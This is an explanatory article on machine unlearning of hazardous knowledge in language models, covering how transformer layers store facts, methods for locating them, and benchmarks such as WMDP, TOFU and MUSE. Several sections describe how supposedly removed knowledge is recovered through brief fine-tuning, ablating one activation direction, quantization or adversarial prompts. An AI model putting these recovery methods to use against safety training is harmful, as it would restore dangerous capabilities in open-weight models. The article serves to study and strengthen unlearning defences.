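# Where in a transformer to intervene when unlearning dangerous knowledge

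## What does it mean to choose where to unlearn, and how is success tested?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Interest in it began with privacy laws that let people ask companies to delete their data. It has since spread to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, whose training text contains personal details, copyrighted books and technical material that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Retraining such a model from scratch without the unwanted text would solve the problem but is too expensive in practice, so unlearning methods adjust the finished model instead.

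A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and every unlearning method changes some of them. Many methods can change all of them. Others change only the weights in a few layers, often on the theory that the knowledge is stored there and that removing it at its source will make it harder to recover. Judging that theory requires some understanding of what the layers do and a test that can distinguish lost knowledge from hidden knowledge.

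### Why it matters whether removal can be undone

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for abuse and withdraw a faulty version. Developers of open-weight models give up that control because anyone can download, run and alter the published weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can switch off any filter that comes with such a model, and that nobody can recall the copies. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, therefore concludes that the remaining risk depends largely on whether safety training survives further training.

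Such further training, or fine-tuning, is cheap. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of it may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that current unlearning methods have usually given way within dozens. The models in question are not weak ones either. On the cyber tests of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models from four to seven months before, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

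A lower standard is enough for a model behind a company's own interface, since knowledge that no prompt can reach does little harm there. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents an unlearning method designed for that case and states that it does not prevent relearning in open models.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks that have the same structure but different weights. *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) describes OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 blocks and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each block computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. Researchers call the running sum at each token position the residual stream.

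Each block adds to the residual stream twice. The first addition comes from its attention layer, the only part of the block that moves information between token positions. For example, to continue the text "Marie Curie was born in the city of", the model needs to bring information from the name to the last position. An attention layer has multiple parallel heads (32 per block in OLMo-7B). Each head uses one weight matrix to compute a query from the vector at the current position, and two more to compute a key and a value at that position and every earlier one. It then sums the values, giving more weight to those whose keys better match the query, and uses a fourth matrix to write the result into the residual stream.

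The second addition comes from the MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"), which processes each position separately. In its simplest form it computes

MLP(x) = W₂ · f(W₁ · x)

Here x is the vector at one position, after some rescaling. The matrix W₁, the up-projection, turns it into a vector several times as long. The function f pushes many of the entries to zero or close to it, and the matrix W₂, the down-projection, maps the result back to the original length. Many recent models add a third matrix that acts as a gate on the long vector. Each entry of the long vector acts as a detector for one row of W₁. When x resembles that row, the layer adds the corresponding column of W₂ to the residual stream. This resembles looking up stored content by a key, so researchers suspected early on that models keep facts in MLP layers.

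In this literature, "layer" can mean part of a block, as in "MLP layer", or a whole block, as in "layer 7". In a model with about 32 blocks, "early" means roughly the first ten and "late" roughly the last ten. Changing block 7 alters the input to every later block but doesn't affect the computation in earlier ones. After the last block, a final matrix converts the residual stream into a probability for each possible next token.

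### Storage site, update site and loss site

An unlearning method starts from two collections of text: a forget set, whose content the model should lose, and a retain set, on which its behaviour should stay the same. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, spell out what success would require. The model's outputs on forget-set prompts should change substantially, and so should its outputs on paraphrases that were not in the set. Outputs on the retain set should stay similar, and the procedure should cost less than retraining. Most methods pack these demands into one number, a loss, which training then pushes down:

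total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The factor α sets the weight of the retain set. For hazardous knowledge, the forget set is a rough approximation, because nobody can list every document from which a model learned virology. Li and colleagues used a sample of relevant papers and relied on the unlearning to spread to the rest of the subject.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter standard called true forgetting, in which the model behaves like one that never saw the forget set in training. None of the methods it surveys meets this standard. A model can fall short because its internal representations still carry a weakened trace of the knowledge, or because it has only stopped producing the knowledge under ordinary prompts.

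"Where" a method unlearns can mean several things, and papers often don't distinguish between them. The storage site is the set of weights that encode the knowledge. The update site is the set of weights that the method may change. The loss site is the layer, or the final output, at which the method computes its forget loss. A developer chooses the update site and the loss site, but can only estimate the storage site because it is a property of the model.

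Training computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights accordingly. A loss computed at block 7 does not depend on blocks 8 and above, so it produces no adjustment to their weights. Within that limit, the loss layer and the weights to update can be chosen freely. For example, *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) treats the loss layer, the layers to update and the subset of weights within them as separate settings to tune.

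In RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a widely used method for removing hazardous knowledge, the layer where the loss is applied can differ from the layers where weights change. RMU pushes the residual stream for forget-set text towards a random direction. *REVS* (2024) uses it as a comparison method for deleting social security numbers and email addresses from Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers. The loss is applied at layer 7, and only the weights in layers 5, 6 and 7 change. *REVS* uses the same layer numbers for GPT-J-6B, an older model with a different design, so the choice looks more like a convention than a finding about where either model stores email addresses.

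Suppose the weights encoding one of those addresses are in block 15, and unlearning leaves them unchanged. The model fails to produce the address because block 15 receives scrambled input, so anyone who can unscramble the input can recover the address. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) describes a similar case. Arditi and Chughtai removed a single direction from the activations (the vectors a model computes while processing text) of an RMU model and recovered a significant fraction of the original knowledge.

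Li and colleagues picked their layer by trying every one from the third to the last, and trained only the MLP layers because "those encode knowledge in the model". A search like this finds the layer where disruption gives the best benchmark score, which may or may not be where the knowledge is stored.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, deliberately applied unlearning to layers that didn't hold the target facts. They first taught a model random birthdays while keeping the second half of its layers frozen, until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. The new facts could therefore only be in the first half. Then they froze the first half and ran unlearning on the second. Accuracy fell to 35%, which would look like substantial forgetting on a benchmark. But retraining on some of the facts quickly brought accuracy on the others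 back to 83%.

| Case | Loss site | Update site | Storage site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted fine-tuning | Final output | All weights | Unknown, but within the update site |
| RMU on Llama-3-8B in *REVS* | Layer 7 | Layers 5 to 7 | Unknown |
| Birthday experiment of Deeb and Roger | Final output | Second half of the layers | First half of the layers |

Untargeted fine-tuning can update every weight in the model, so it cannot miss the storage site the way the birthday experiment did. But training may still change some weights very little.

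### The benchmarks

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, measures hazardous knowledge. The version Li and colleagues describe has 4,157 expert-written questions: 1,520 on biosecurity, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. Each has four answer choices, so random guessing scores about 25%. A score well below that would be suspicious, because a model can only avoid the right answer systematically if something in it still distinguishes that answer from the others. The questions cover precursors to dangerous knowledge and closely related topics rather than the most dangerous information. To check the proxy, the team also tested models on 122 biology questions that it considered too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. The usual forget set consists of technical papers and documents, and the usual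 retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still follows this arrangement.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, uses profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 question-answer pairs each. Experimenters fine-tune a model on all the profiles and then try to make it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of them, as *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) describes. Because no real text mentions these authors, experimenters can easily produce a comparison model that never learned about them.

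*MUSE* (2024) tests unlearning on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. For each, it checks whether the model can still recite the original text and whether it can still answer questions about the content. For the novels, the retain set is a fan encyclopedia of the same stories, so a method has to remove the novels' wording while keeping general knowledge of their world.

These benchmarks cover different kinds of knowledge. TOFU covers details cued by a name, the recitation part of MUSE covers text the model has memorized word for word, and WMDP covers a whole technical domain. Success on one is weak evidence of success on the others. How the model learned the knowledge also matters. Deeb and Roger found that two of the three methods they tried removed freshly fine-tuned birthdays far more thoroughly than facts from the original training, so results on TOFU may overstate how well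 a method works.

### The tests

The simplest test is to change the wording of the question. If a method has only taught the model to avoid certain phrases, a paraphrase or a switch to multiple choice may still bring out the answer. In a multiple-choice test, the model doesn't need to write a reply, because the experimenter compares the probabilities it gives to the letters A, B, C and D. Deeb and Roger unlearned facts written as plain sentences and tested them with multiple-choice questions.

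A probe is a small classifier trained to read the right answer from the model's activations. Li and colleagues trained probes at every layer on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which Li and colleagues took as evidence that their method had not merely masked the knowledge. Deeb and Roger object that probes read activations, not weights, and that adversarial prompts still extract knowledge from RMU models on which probes fail. The block 15 example shows how a probe can fail while the knowledge remains, because a probe at that point reads the scrambled stream and not the intact weights.

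Quantization means storing each weight with fewer digits, and people routinely do it to run models on cheaper hardware. Unlearning often changes weights only slightly, so the changed weights can round to the same values as the originals. The knowledge then comes back even though no attacker tried to recover it. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) aims to make unlearning survive quantization and tests for this on MUSE.

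The most demanding of these tests is relearning, which involves fine-tuning the unlearned model and checking whether the knowledge returns. This proves little if the fine-tuning data includes the facts used in the final test, because even a model that had never known them would learn them. Counting the training steps needed does not solve the problem, because there is no reliable baseline for telling hidden knowledge from new learning.

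The fair version splits the forgotten facts at random, trains the model on one half and measures accuracy only on the other. If the facts are independent, the first half contains no information about the second, so any gain on the second must come from what the weights still held. We should expect such a gain if unlearning only hid the facts, because it treated both halves alike and reversing it for one half tends to reverse it for the other. The exact proportions don't matter much. Deeb and Roger, who designed this test, divided each set of facts into five parts of 157 questions, trained on four and measured accuracy on the fifth.

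The test works only if the facts are independent of one another. The researchers therefore filtered WMDP, where several questions can draw on the same piece of information. They also ran the retraining on a model that had never seen the random birthdays, and its accuracy on the held-out ones never rose above 31.2%. Their definition of removal also relies on independence, in this case between the weights and the fact. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after successful unlearning should not be predictably different.

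The result is harder to interpret when retraining fails to recover the facts than when it succeeds. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not expose the rest. Retraining can also fail because it was done poorly, so they tried six learning rates (the size of the training steps) and reported the best result. The test doesn't work well for skills such as programming, which do not divide into independent pieces.

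To compare methods, one needs to know how much of the loss the attack reversed:

recovered share = (accuracy after attack − accuracy after unlearning) / (original accuracy − accuracy after unlearning)

If unlearning lowers accuracy from 60% to 30% and an attack raises it back to 55%, the recovered share is (55 − 30) / (60 − 30), or 83%. For the birthdays, where accuracy fell from 98% to 35% and returned to 83%, the recovered share is 76%.

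Deeb and Roger report a different measure, the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy after the attack divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. In the first example that would be 55/60, or 92%, if retraining left the original model at 60%. This ratio includes correct guesses, so a model that had lost everything and guessed with 25% accuracy would still get 25/60, or 42%. Their headline figure of at least 88% for facts from pretraining therefore does not mean that 88% of the lost knowledge came back.

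The recovered share magnifies noise when the original fall in accuracy was small. With 157 held-out questions and two runs, Deeb and Roger estimate the uncertainty of a measured accuracy at up to 5.5 percentage points. If the original fall was 30 points, an error of that size can shift the recovered share by 18 points, so a ten-point gap between two methods at this sample size is not a reason to prefer either.

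## How do researchers find where a model stores something?

To aim unlearning at the weights that encode some knowledge, a developer first has to estimate where those weights are, which researchers call localization. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) defines localization as finding which parts of a network matter for a chosen behaviour. This is broader than finding where knowledge is stored, because a part can matter for an answer without storing any of the information in it. None of the common methods measures storage directly, so interpreting a result depends on knowing what the method does measure.

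### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing for facts. The method runs the model three times on a prompt that it completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of".

In the clean run, the experimenter records every activation and the probability of the right answer, "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the probability drops. In the restoration run, the experimenter adds the same noise but replaces the activation at one layer and token position with its value from the clean run, then lets the rest of the model compute as usual. If the probability recovers, the restored activation carried information that the model needed.

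Suppose the right answer has probability 0.80 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.50 with one layer restored. Then

effect of the layer = 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40

Restoring this layer therefore recovers 57% of the 0.70 drop caused by the noise. The experimenter repeats the third run for each layer and position, then averages the results over many facts. Meng and colleagues averaged across 1,000 statements for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 blocks. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring the residual stream at block 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

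The 8.7 points don't measure how much of the facts block 15 holds, because the residual stream there contains everything that earlier blocks wrote. Restoring the stream one block later would repair much of the same damage. To measure a single layer's contribution, experimenters restore only what that layer adds to the stream. They often restore five or ten neighbouring layers together, which makes the estimate less precise.

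The noise also destroys everything about the subject, including its name. A layer that only helps the model recognize the Space Needle would therefore score well, even if another layer supplied the city. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that causal methods seem to locate the area related to the entity, not the whole fact. Researchers still use causal tracing for unlearning. In *KUDA*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it to choose which layers to change when removing hazardous knowledge.

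### Attribution patching

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, which means overwriting an activation in one run with its value from another. Some experimenters replace the subject with a different name instead of adding noise, or insert corrupted values into a clean run. Each version needs a separate run for every part tested. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights.

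Attribution patching replaces all those runs with a linear estimate:

estimated effect = (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂p/∂a

Here a is the activation of one part, p is the probability of the right answer, and the derivative is the rate at which p changes with a. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every part at once.

The estimate can be far off. In the example above, suppose that moving the layer's output from the corrupted to the clean value raises the log-odds of the right answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), at a steady rate. The first 1% of the move raises the probability by about 0.002. Extrapolating to the full move gives an effect of 0.20, half the true value, because probability rises more slowly near 0.10 than near 0.50.

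Kramár and colleagues describe two ways attribution patching can miss important parts of a model. First, an attention head may already give nearly all its weight to one token, so a small change to a key has no effect even though replacing the key would. Second, a part may affect the output both directly and through later layers, with opposite signs, so a small error in estimating one effect can make the total look like zero. They recommend using attribution patching as a filter and then checking the highest-scoring parts with real patching, which removes parts that scored too high. Finding parts that scored too low also requires patching random groups of the remaining parts.

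Attribution patching appears to be particularly inaccurate for factual recall. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured its error on the five model parts with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. On Llama-3.1-8B, the error was 53% for factual recall and 20% for completing a sentence with the right one of two names. Correcting for curvature reduced the first error only to 49%, but the second to 3.5%. Factual recall also had the largest error in every other model where they compared it with another task. They trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the change, so you cannot detect it by inspecting the patched part alone.

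Other comparisons also found that the estimates predict true patching effects poorly. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that they explained only 27% of the variance in those effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between the two in one robot-control model (r = 0.089).

### Path patching

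A layer can affect the answer by several routes. Consider a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add to a residual stream:

output = x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x))

Layer f₀ affects the model's output both directly and by changing the input to f₁. Ordinary activation patching replaces f₀'s output along both paths, while path patching replaces it along only one.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced path patching to study how attention heads in GPT-2 influence one another. Researchers change the output of a sending head, hold the other attention heads at their original values and record what the receiving part would compute. They then insert that value into an otherwise normal run. The resulting change in the output measures the sender's influence on the receiver, excluding any influence that passes through other heads.

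Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended this to any set of paths, to test how much a proposed localization leaves out. They feed unrelated text into every path assumed to be unimportant and measure how much the result changes. They tested a standard account of how certain attention heads in a two-layer model continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. Even in a model this small, the account explained only 28% of those heads' effect, and adding further paths raised this to 49%.

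### Probes and the logit lens

Researchers can also look for the answer inside the model without changing anything, by training a probe on the residual stream after each layer and seeing where its accuracy rises. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) did this for athletes and their sports in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. Accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They took the MLP layers in those ranges to be the ones that look up the sport.

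A probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information or which kind of layer added it. Guo and colleagues also found attention heads after layer 2 that affected how the stream represented the sport, but left them out because earlier work attributed most of the lookup to MLP layers. A probe also needs a small set of possible answers. The sports data have three, but CounterFact, a widely used collection of facts about many subjects, has too many.

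The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, shows what a model would output if it stopped after an earlier block. It takes the matrix that produces the token probabilities after the last block and applies it after the earlier one, which requires no training. In GPT-2, the resulting predictions often resemble the final output long before the last block.

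But information can be present in a form that this matrix does not reveal. In the post's example, a sentence uses the word "plasma", then repeats its wording up to the point where "plasma" should come again. The model predicts the word correctly, but it becomes the top guess only in the very last layers. The model must have carried some representation of the word until then. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for two other model families, BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that the same feature may be represented differently from layer to layer. It addresses this by training a separate translation for each layer. If the plain logit lens does not show a fact at some layer, that is therefore only weak evidence that the layer's stream lacks it.

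### Forget-to-retain gradient scores

Some unlearning papers skip the question of how the model produces an answer and measure how the losses respond to the weights. Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, score each layer by

score = ‖∇L_forget‖ / (‖∇L_retain‖ + ε)

The numerator is the length of the forget loss's gradient with respect to the layer's weights, which indicates how strongly small changes to those weights could alter the forget loss. The denominator uses the same measure for the retain loss, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A layer with gradient lengths of 6 and 3 scores about 2. A layer with lengths of 2 and 0.5 scores about 4 and ranks higher, even though changing its weights affects the forget loss less. Ranjan and colleagues start with the highest-scoring layers above a threshold and add more if the model still reproduces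 too much of the forget set.

This is a sensible way to look for forgetting with few side effects, but a poor measure of storage. Changing a layer can have a large effect on the forget loss because it scrambles the input to the layers that hold the knowledge, as in the block 15 example in the previous section. The gradient also describes only the effect of small changes to the original weights, and unlearning may change them much more.

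### Fact lookup and fact extraction

The methods differ in where they look for an effect:

| Method | Quantity measured | Point of measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Gain in the right answer's probability after restoring an activation | Output |
| Attribution patching | Linear estimate of a patching effect | Output |
| Path patching | Effect of one part along a chosen route | Output, through a chosen later part if desired |
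| Linear probe | Accuracy of a classifier that reads the answer | Residual stream |
| Logit lens | Token probabilities if the model stopped early | Residual stream, in output form |
| Gradient score | Sensitivity of the forget loss relative to the retain loss | Usually the output |

Recalling a fact seems to involve at least two stages. The first is fact lookup, in which some layers add the information to the residual stream, for example that an athlete plays basketball. The second is fact extraction, in which later layers move this information to the last position and turn it into the word "basketball". Guo and colleagues argue that "output tracing" methods, which score parts of a model only by their effect on the output, favour the parts involved in extraction.

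For example, suppose that four MLP layers each supply a quarter of the evidence for "basketball", measured in log-odds, and that one later attention head copies all of it to the output. The clean and corrupted probabilities are again 0.80 and 0.10. Restoring one of the MLP layers raises the probability to 0.21, an effect of 0.11. Restoring the head raises it to 0.80, an effect of 0.70. Anyone who selects the part with the largest effect will choose the head, even though it stores nothing about the athlete. Averaging over many athletes can strengthen this bias, because the same head may serve all of them while the lookup for each uses different weights.

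Tracing can also find parts that affect the output but have nothing to do with the fact. If a model is asked which of two animals is bigger, for example, tracing would find parts that hold facts about animals, but also parts that favour common words. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who give this example, suggest adding matched questions about which animal is smaller, so that the preference for common words cancels out.

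Guo and colleagues used path patching to find the lookup stage for CounterFact. They first found the heads and MLP layers that affect the output directly, and treated these as the extraction stage. Then they measured how much each MLP layer affects the answer through the extraction stage, and took the layers with the largest effects as their estimate of the lookup stage. If unlearning changes only the extraction stage, the information still enters the residual stream, where another prompt or some retraining may recover it.

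Their own comparison only partly supports the argument, because output tracing doesn't always miss the layers that supply a fact. For 16 CounterFact facts, attribution patching selected 60% of the weights in the extraction MLP layers and 9% of those in the lookup layers, as the argument predicts. Causal tracing selected 30% of the extraction weights and 36% of the lookup weights. It found lookup layers for CounterFact in Gemma-2-9B, but favoured extraction layers in Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B. The strong effect that Meng and colleagues found at the subject's name in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL also looks more like lookup than extraction.

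### Does tracing show where to edit?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing helps researchers choose which layer to change. They used GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and 652 CounterFact facts that it completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at each layer as a share of the total loss (0.57 in the example above). They restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and took the highest value across token positions.

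They then used ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, to replace each fact with a false one. ROME changes one matrix, the down-projection of a single MLP layer. Its usual choice in GPT-J is layer 6, which comes from averaged tracing results. Hase and colleagues tried layer 6 and eight others from the first to the last, and scored each edit by

edit score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

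where p is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit fully succeeded.

The tracing effect did little to predict the score, although the two should rise together if editing works best where the model stores a fact. Their correlation was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects well away from layer 6, for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet ROME could still change them at layer 6. Across all the edits, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6% of the variance in the score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8%.

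These percentages need careful interpretation because ROME's scores left little variation for tracing to explain. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, layer 28. Failures there probably account for much of the apparent importance of the choice of layer.

The later experiments are less open to this objection. Hase and colleagues added three editing methods: MEMIT, which spreads a ROME-like change over several layers, and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five. They also added four tasks. The closest to unlearning was erasing the fact by lowering the probability of the right answer. Two others were strengthening the fact and making the model give the answer it had given under noise. The ​fourth, forcing the right answer from a noisy prompt, closely imitates causal tracing. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained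 58.5% of the variance on average, and adding the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2%. The relationship was clearest in the task that imitated tracing, but even there, editing a fixed early-to-middle layer worked better than editing the layer with the strongest trace. The main result also held with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and a different localization method.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers add to the residual stream. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." One difficulty they acknowledge is that it should matter where information enters, because later layers depend on receiving the right input and swapping layers around badly damages a transformer. They conclude that tracing finds where representations carry a fact, but not where changing the weights would best alter the answer.

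For unlearning, it matters whether an edit removes a fact or only overrides it. Hase and colleagues measured what the model answered after an edit, but didn't try to recover the old fact by retraining. An edit that overrides a fact from another layer counts as a success on their measure, but it may leave the original weights intact, as unlearning did in Deeb and Roger's birthday experiment. The results are a good reason not to choose an editing layer by causal tracing, but they don't show whether changing the place where a fact is actually stored would make it harder to recover.

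### The circularity problem

The same results undermine a common way of checking localization. Researchers often edit the part of the model that a method identified, see the expected change in behaviour and conclude that the method was right. If edits at many layers work equally well, a successful edit at one layer is very little evidence that the method found where the knowledge is stored.

Researchers can instead compare localization methods with one another. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares causal tracing with gradient attribution, with switching off groups of MLP layers, and with trial edits at different layers. Agreement would rule out some errors peculiar to one method. But methods that all measure effects on the output can share a bias toward the extraction stage and so agree on the wrong place. Boglioni and colleagues call the approach circular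 because, without an independent reference, comparing one attribution method with another measures whether they agree, not whether either is correct. The problem also affects the comparison by Guo and colleagues, since they used their own analysis to decide which layers counted as lookup.

Researchers can also test a localization method by deleting the neurons it identifies. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* describes such a test for memorized text. Every method struggled to erase the target passage while keeping others, and the neurons selected tended to matter for other passages too.

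Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, look for storage more directly by copying weights instead of activations. They take two models with the same architecture, one of which has had extra training in some ability, and copy its weights into the other model one part at a time. If a copied part restores the internal state associated with the ability, its weights probably contribute to that ability. A part that only passes on signals from earlier layers should have little effect, because the receiving model still lacks those signals. Sun and colleagues tested this on instruction following, not on facts. Applying it to hazardous knowledge would require a closely matched model without that knowledge, and copying one part at a time could miss knowledge that works only when several parts are present. Boglioni and colleagues don't have to infer where knowledge is stored, because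 they choose the location before training the knowledge into the model.

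## Do attention or MLP layers hold facts that a cue retrieves?

Many facts in a language model work like entries in a lookup table, where a cue such as "the Space Needle" retrieves content such as "Seattle". The stored link is a keyed association, with the cue as the key and the content as the value.

The standard view is that MLP layers hold the facts that a cue retrieves, and attention layers carry those facts to where the model uses them. This view is based on the algebra of the MLP layer and on experiments with older models such as GPT-2. Experiments on newer models, and proofs about what small transformers can do, suggest that attention layers and input embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first block) may also hold some of the facts.

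### The MLP layer as a memory

An MLP layer computes W₂ · f(W₁ · x). Let kᵢ be the i-th row of W₁ and vᵢ the i-th column of W₂. The first matrix and the function f turn x into a list of coefficients,

mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

and multiplying W₂ by this list adds up its columns, each scaled by its coefficient:

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

The rows of W₁ are therefore the keys, and the columns of W₂ are their values. This rewrites the formula exactly, apart from constant terms that some models add. The number of pairs, n, is typically four times the length of x, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). In models with a gate, the coefficient becomes a product, mᵢ = (aᵢ · x) × f(gᵢ · x), where aᵢ is a row of the up-projection and gᵢ is a row of the gate matrix. The gate helps determine which values the layer returns, but the values are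 still the columns of the down-projection, W₂.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out that an MLP layer is almost the same as an older design called a neural memory, except that a neural memory's coefficients must sum to 1. They also noted that MLP layers make up about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights, so it would be surprising if they stored little.

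To find out what the pairs contain, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and sampled 10 of the 4,096 keys in each layer. For each key, they retrieved the 25 training passages with the highest coefficients. Graduate students found a recurring pattern in the passages for every key. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were superficial, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16, most were based on meaning, such as passages about television shows.

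They then applied the model's output matrix to each value vector to find the word it made most likely. In the upper layers, this word matched the next word in the key's top passage up to 3.5% of the time, against 0.0004% for a random guess. These key-value pairs link a pattern to a likely next word, and the published examples don't look much like facts about a named person or place.

The layer also combines hundreds of values at a time. In at least 68% of cases, its total output favoured a word that none of the individual values favoured. A fact in such a layer would probably involve many pairs, so deleting one pair would not cleanly delete one fact.

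### How facts in one matrix interfere

Meng and colleagues describe the same layer differently. They treat W₂ as one shared memory whose key is the whole list of coefficients. In its simplest form, such a memory is a sum,

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

in which each term returns its value v, scaled by the overlap between the query and its key k.

Suppose a memory holds two facts, with keys k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and values v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1). Both keys have length 1, and their overlap k₁ · k₂ is 0.6. Looking up the first fact gives

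Wk₁ = v₁ + 0.6 v₂ = (1, 0.6)

The right value still wins, but by a margin of only 0.4. Without any overlap between the keys, the margin would be 1.

In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) call the two parts of such a result the signal and the cross-talk. In an MLP layer they designed, with random keys and values, the cross-talk grows in proportion to √(F log F / (n·d)), where F is the number of facts and n·d, the number of pairs times the length of x, is proportional to the number of weights. A margin just above zero is enough for the layer on its own, but the margin has to be larger inside a transformer because attention delivers queries that differ slightly from the stored keys.

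Interference also makes deletion harder. Subtracting v₁k₁ᵀ removes the first fact, but the query k₁ then returns (0, 0.6), which points in the direction of the second fact's value. The output for k₂ also changes, from (0.6, 1) to (0, 1).

The ROME editing method limits such side effects by using

W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ

where C is the sum of kkᵀ over all the keys, and Λ is the vector that makes k₁ return the desired new value. In the example, C⁻¹k₁ is (1, −0.75). This is at right angles to k₂, so the change has no effect on the second fact. If the desired value is zero, k₁ returns (0, 0) and k₂ still returns (0.6, 1). A real layer has to deal with far more keys than it has dimensions, so no change can avoid them all. ROME estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia text, which keeps the disturbance to common keys small.

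### The evidence from GPT-2

Meng and colleagues focused on MLP layers because of their causal tracing results. At the last token of the subject's name in GPT-2 XL, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points. Restoring attention outputs there raised it by at most 1.6 points, although attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

They also ran a severing test, which restores the residual stream at one block but keeps that token's MLP layers at their corrupted outputs. This removed the benefit of restoring the earliest blocks, so the restored information must have helped mainly by passing through later MLP layers. Severing the attention layers had no comparable effect.

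"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposes that MLP layers in the middle blocks recall a subject's properties at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. It also conjectures that any of these middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* used ROME to write false facts into a single MLP layer of GPT-2 XL. Across 7,500 facts, the edited model preferred the false answer to the true one almost every time, and did so for 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, it preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. These results clearly show that an MLP layer can hold a new association that a cue retrieves. They are much weaker evidence that the same layer held the original fact, since Hase and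 colleagues later found that causal tracing, the method used to locate facts, hardly predicts where such edits work.

ROME's edits also apply in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that the model stores "The Space Needle is in Seattle" separately from the statement that Seattle's iconic landmark is the Space Needle. Removing the fact under one cue can therefore leave it retrievable with the other.

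*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) developed the proposal into a two-stage account. In the first stage, fact lookup, MLP layers in the early and middle blocks add many of the subject's attributes to the vector at the subject's last token. In the second stage, fact extraction, attention layers in later blocks extract the attribute that completes the prompt.

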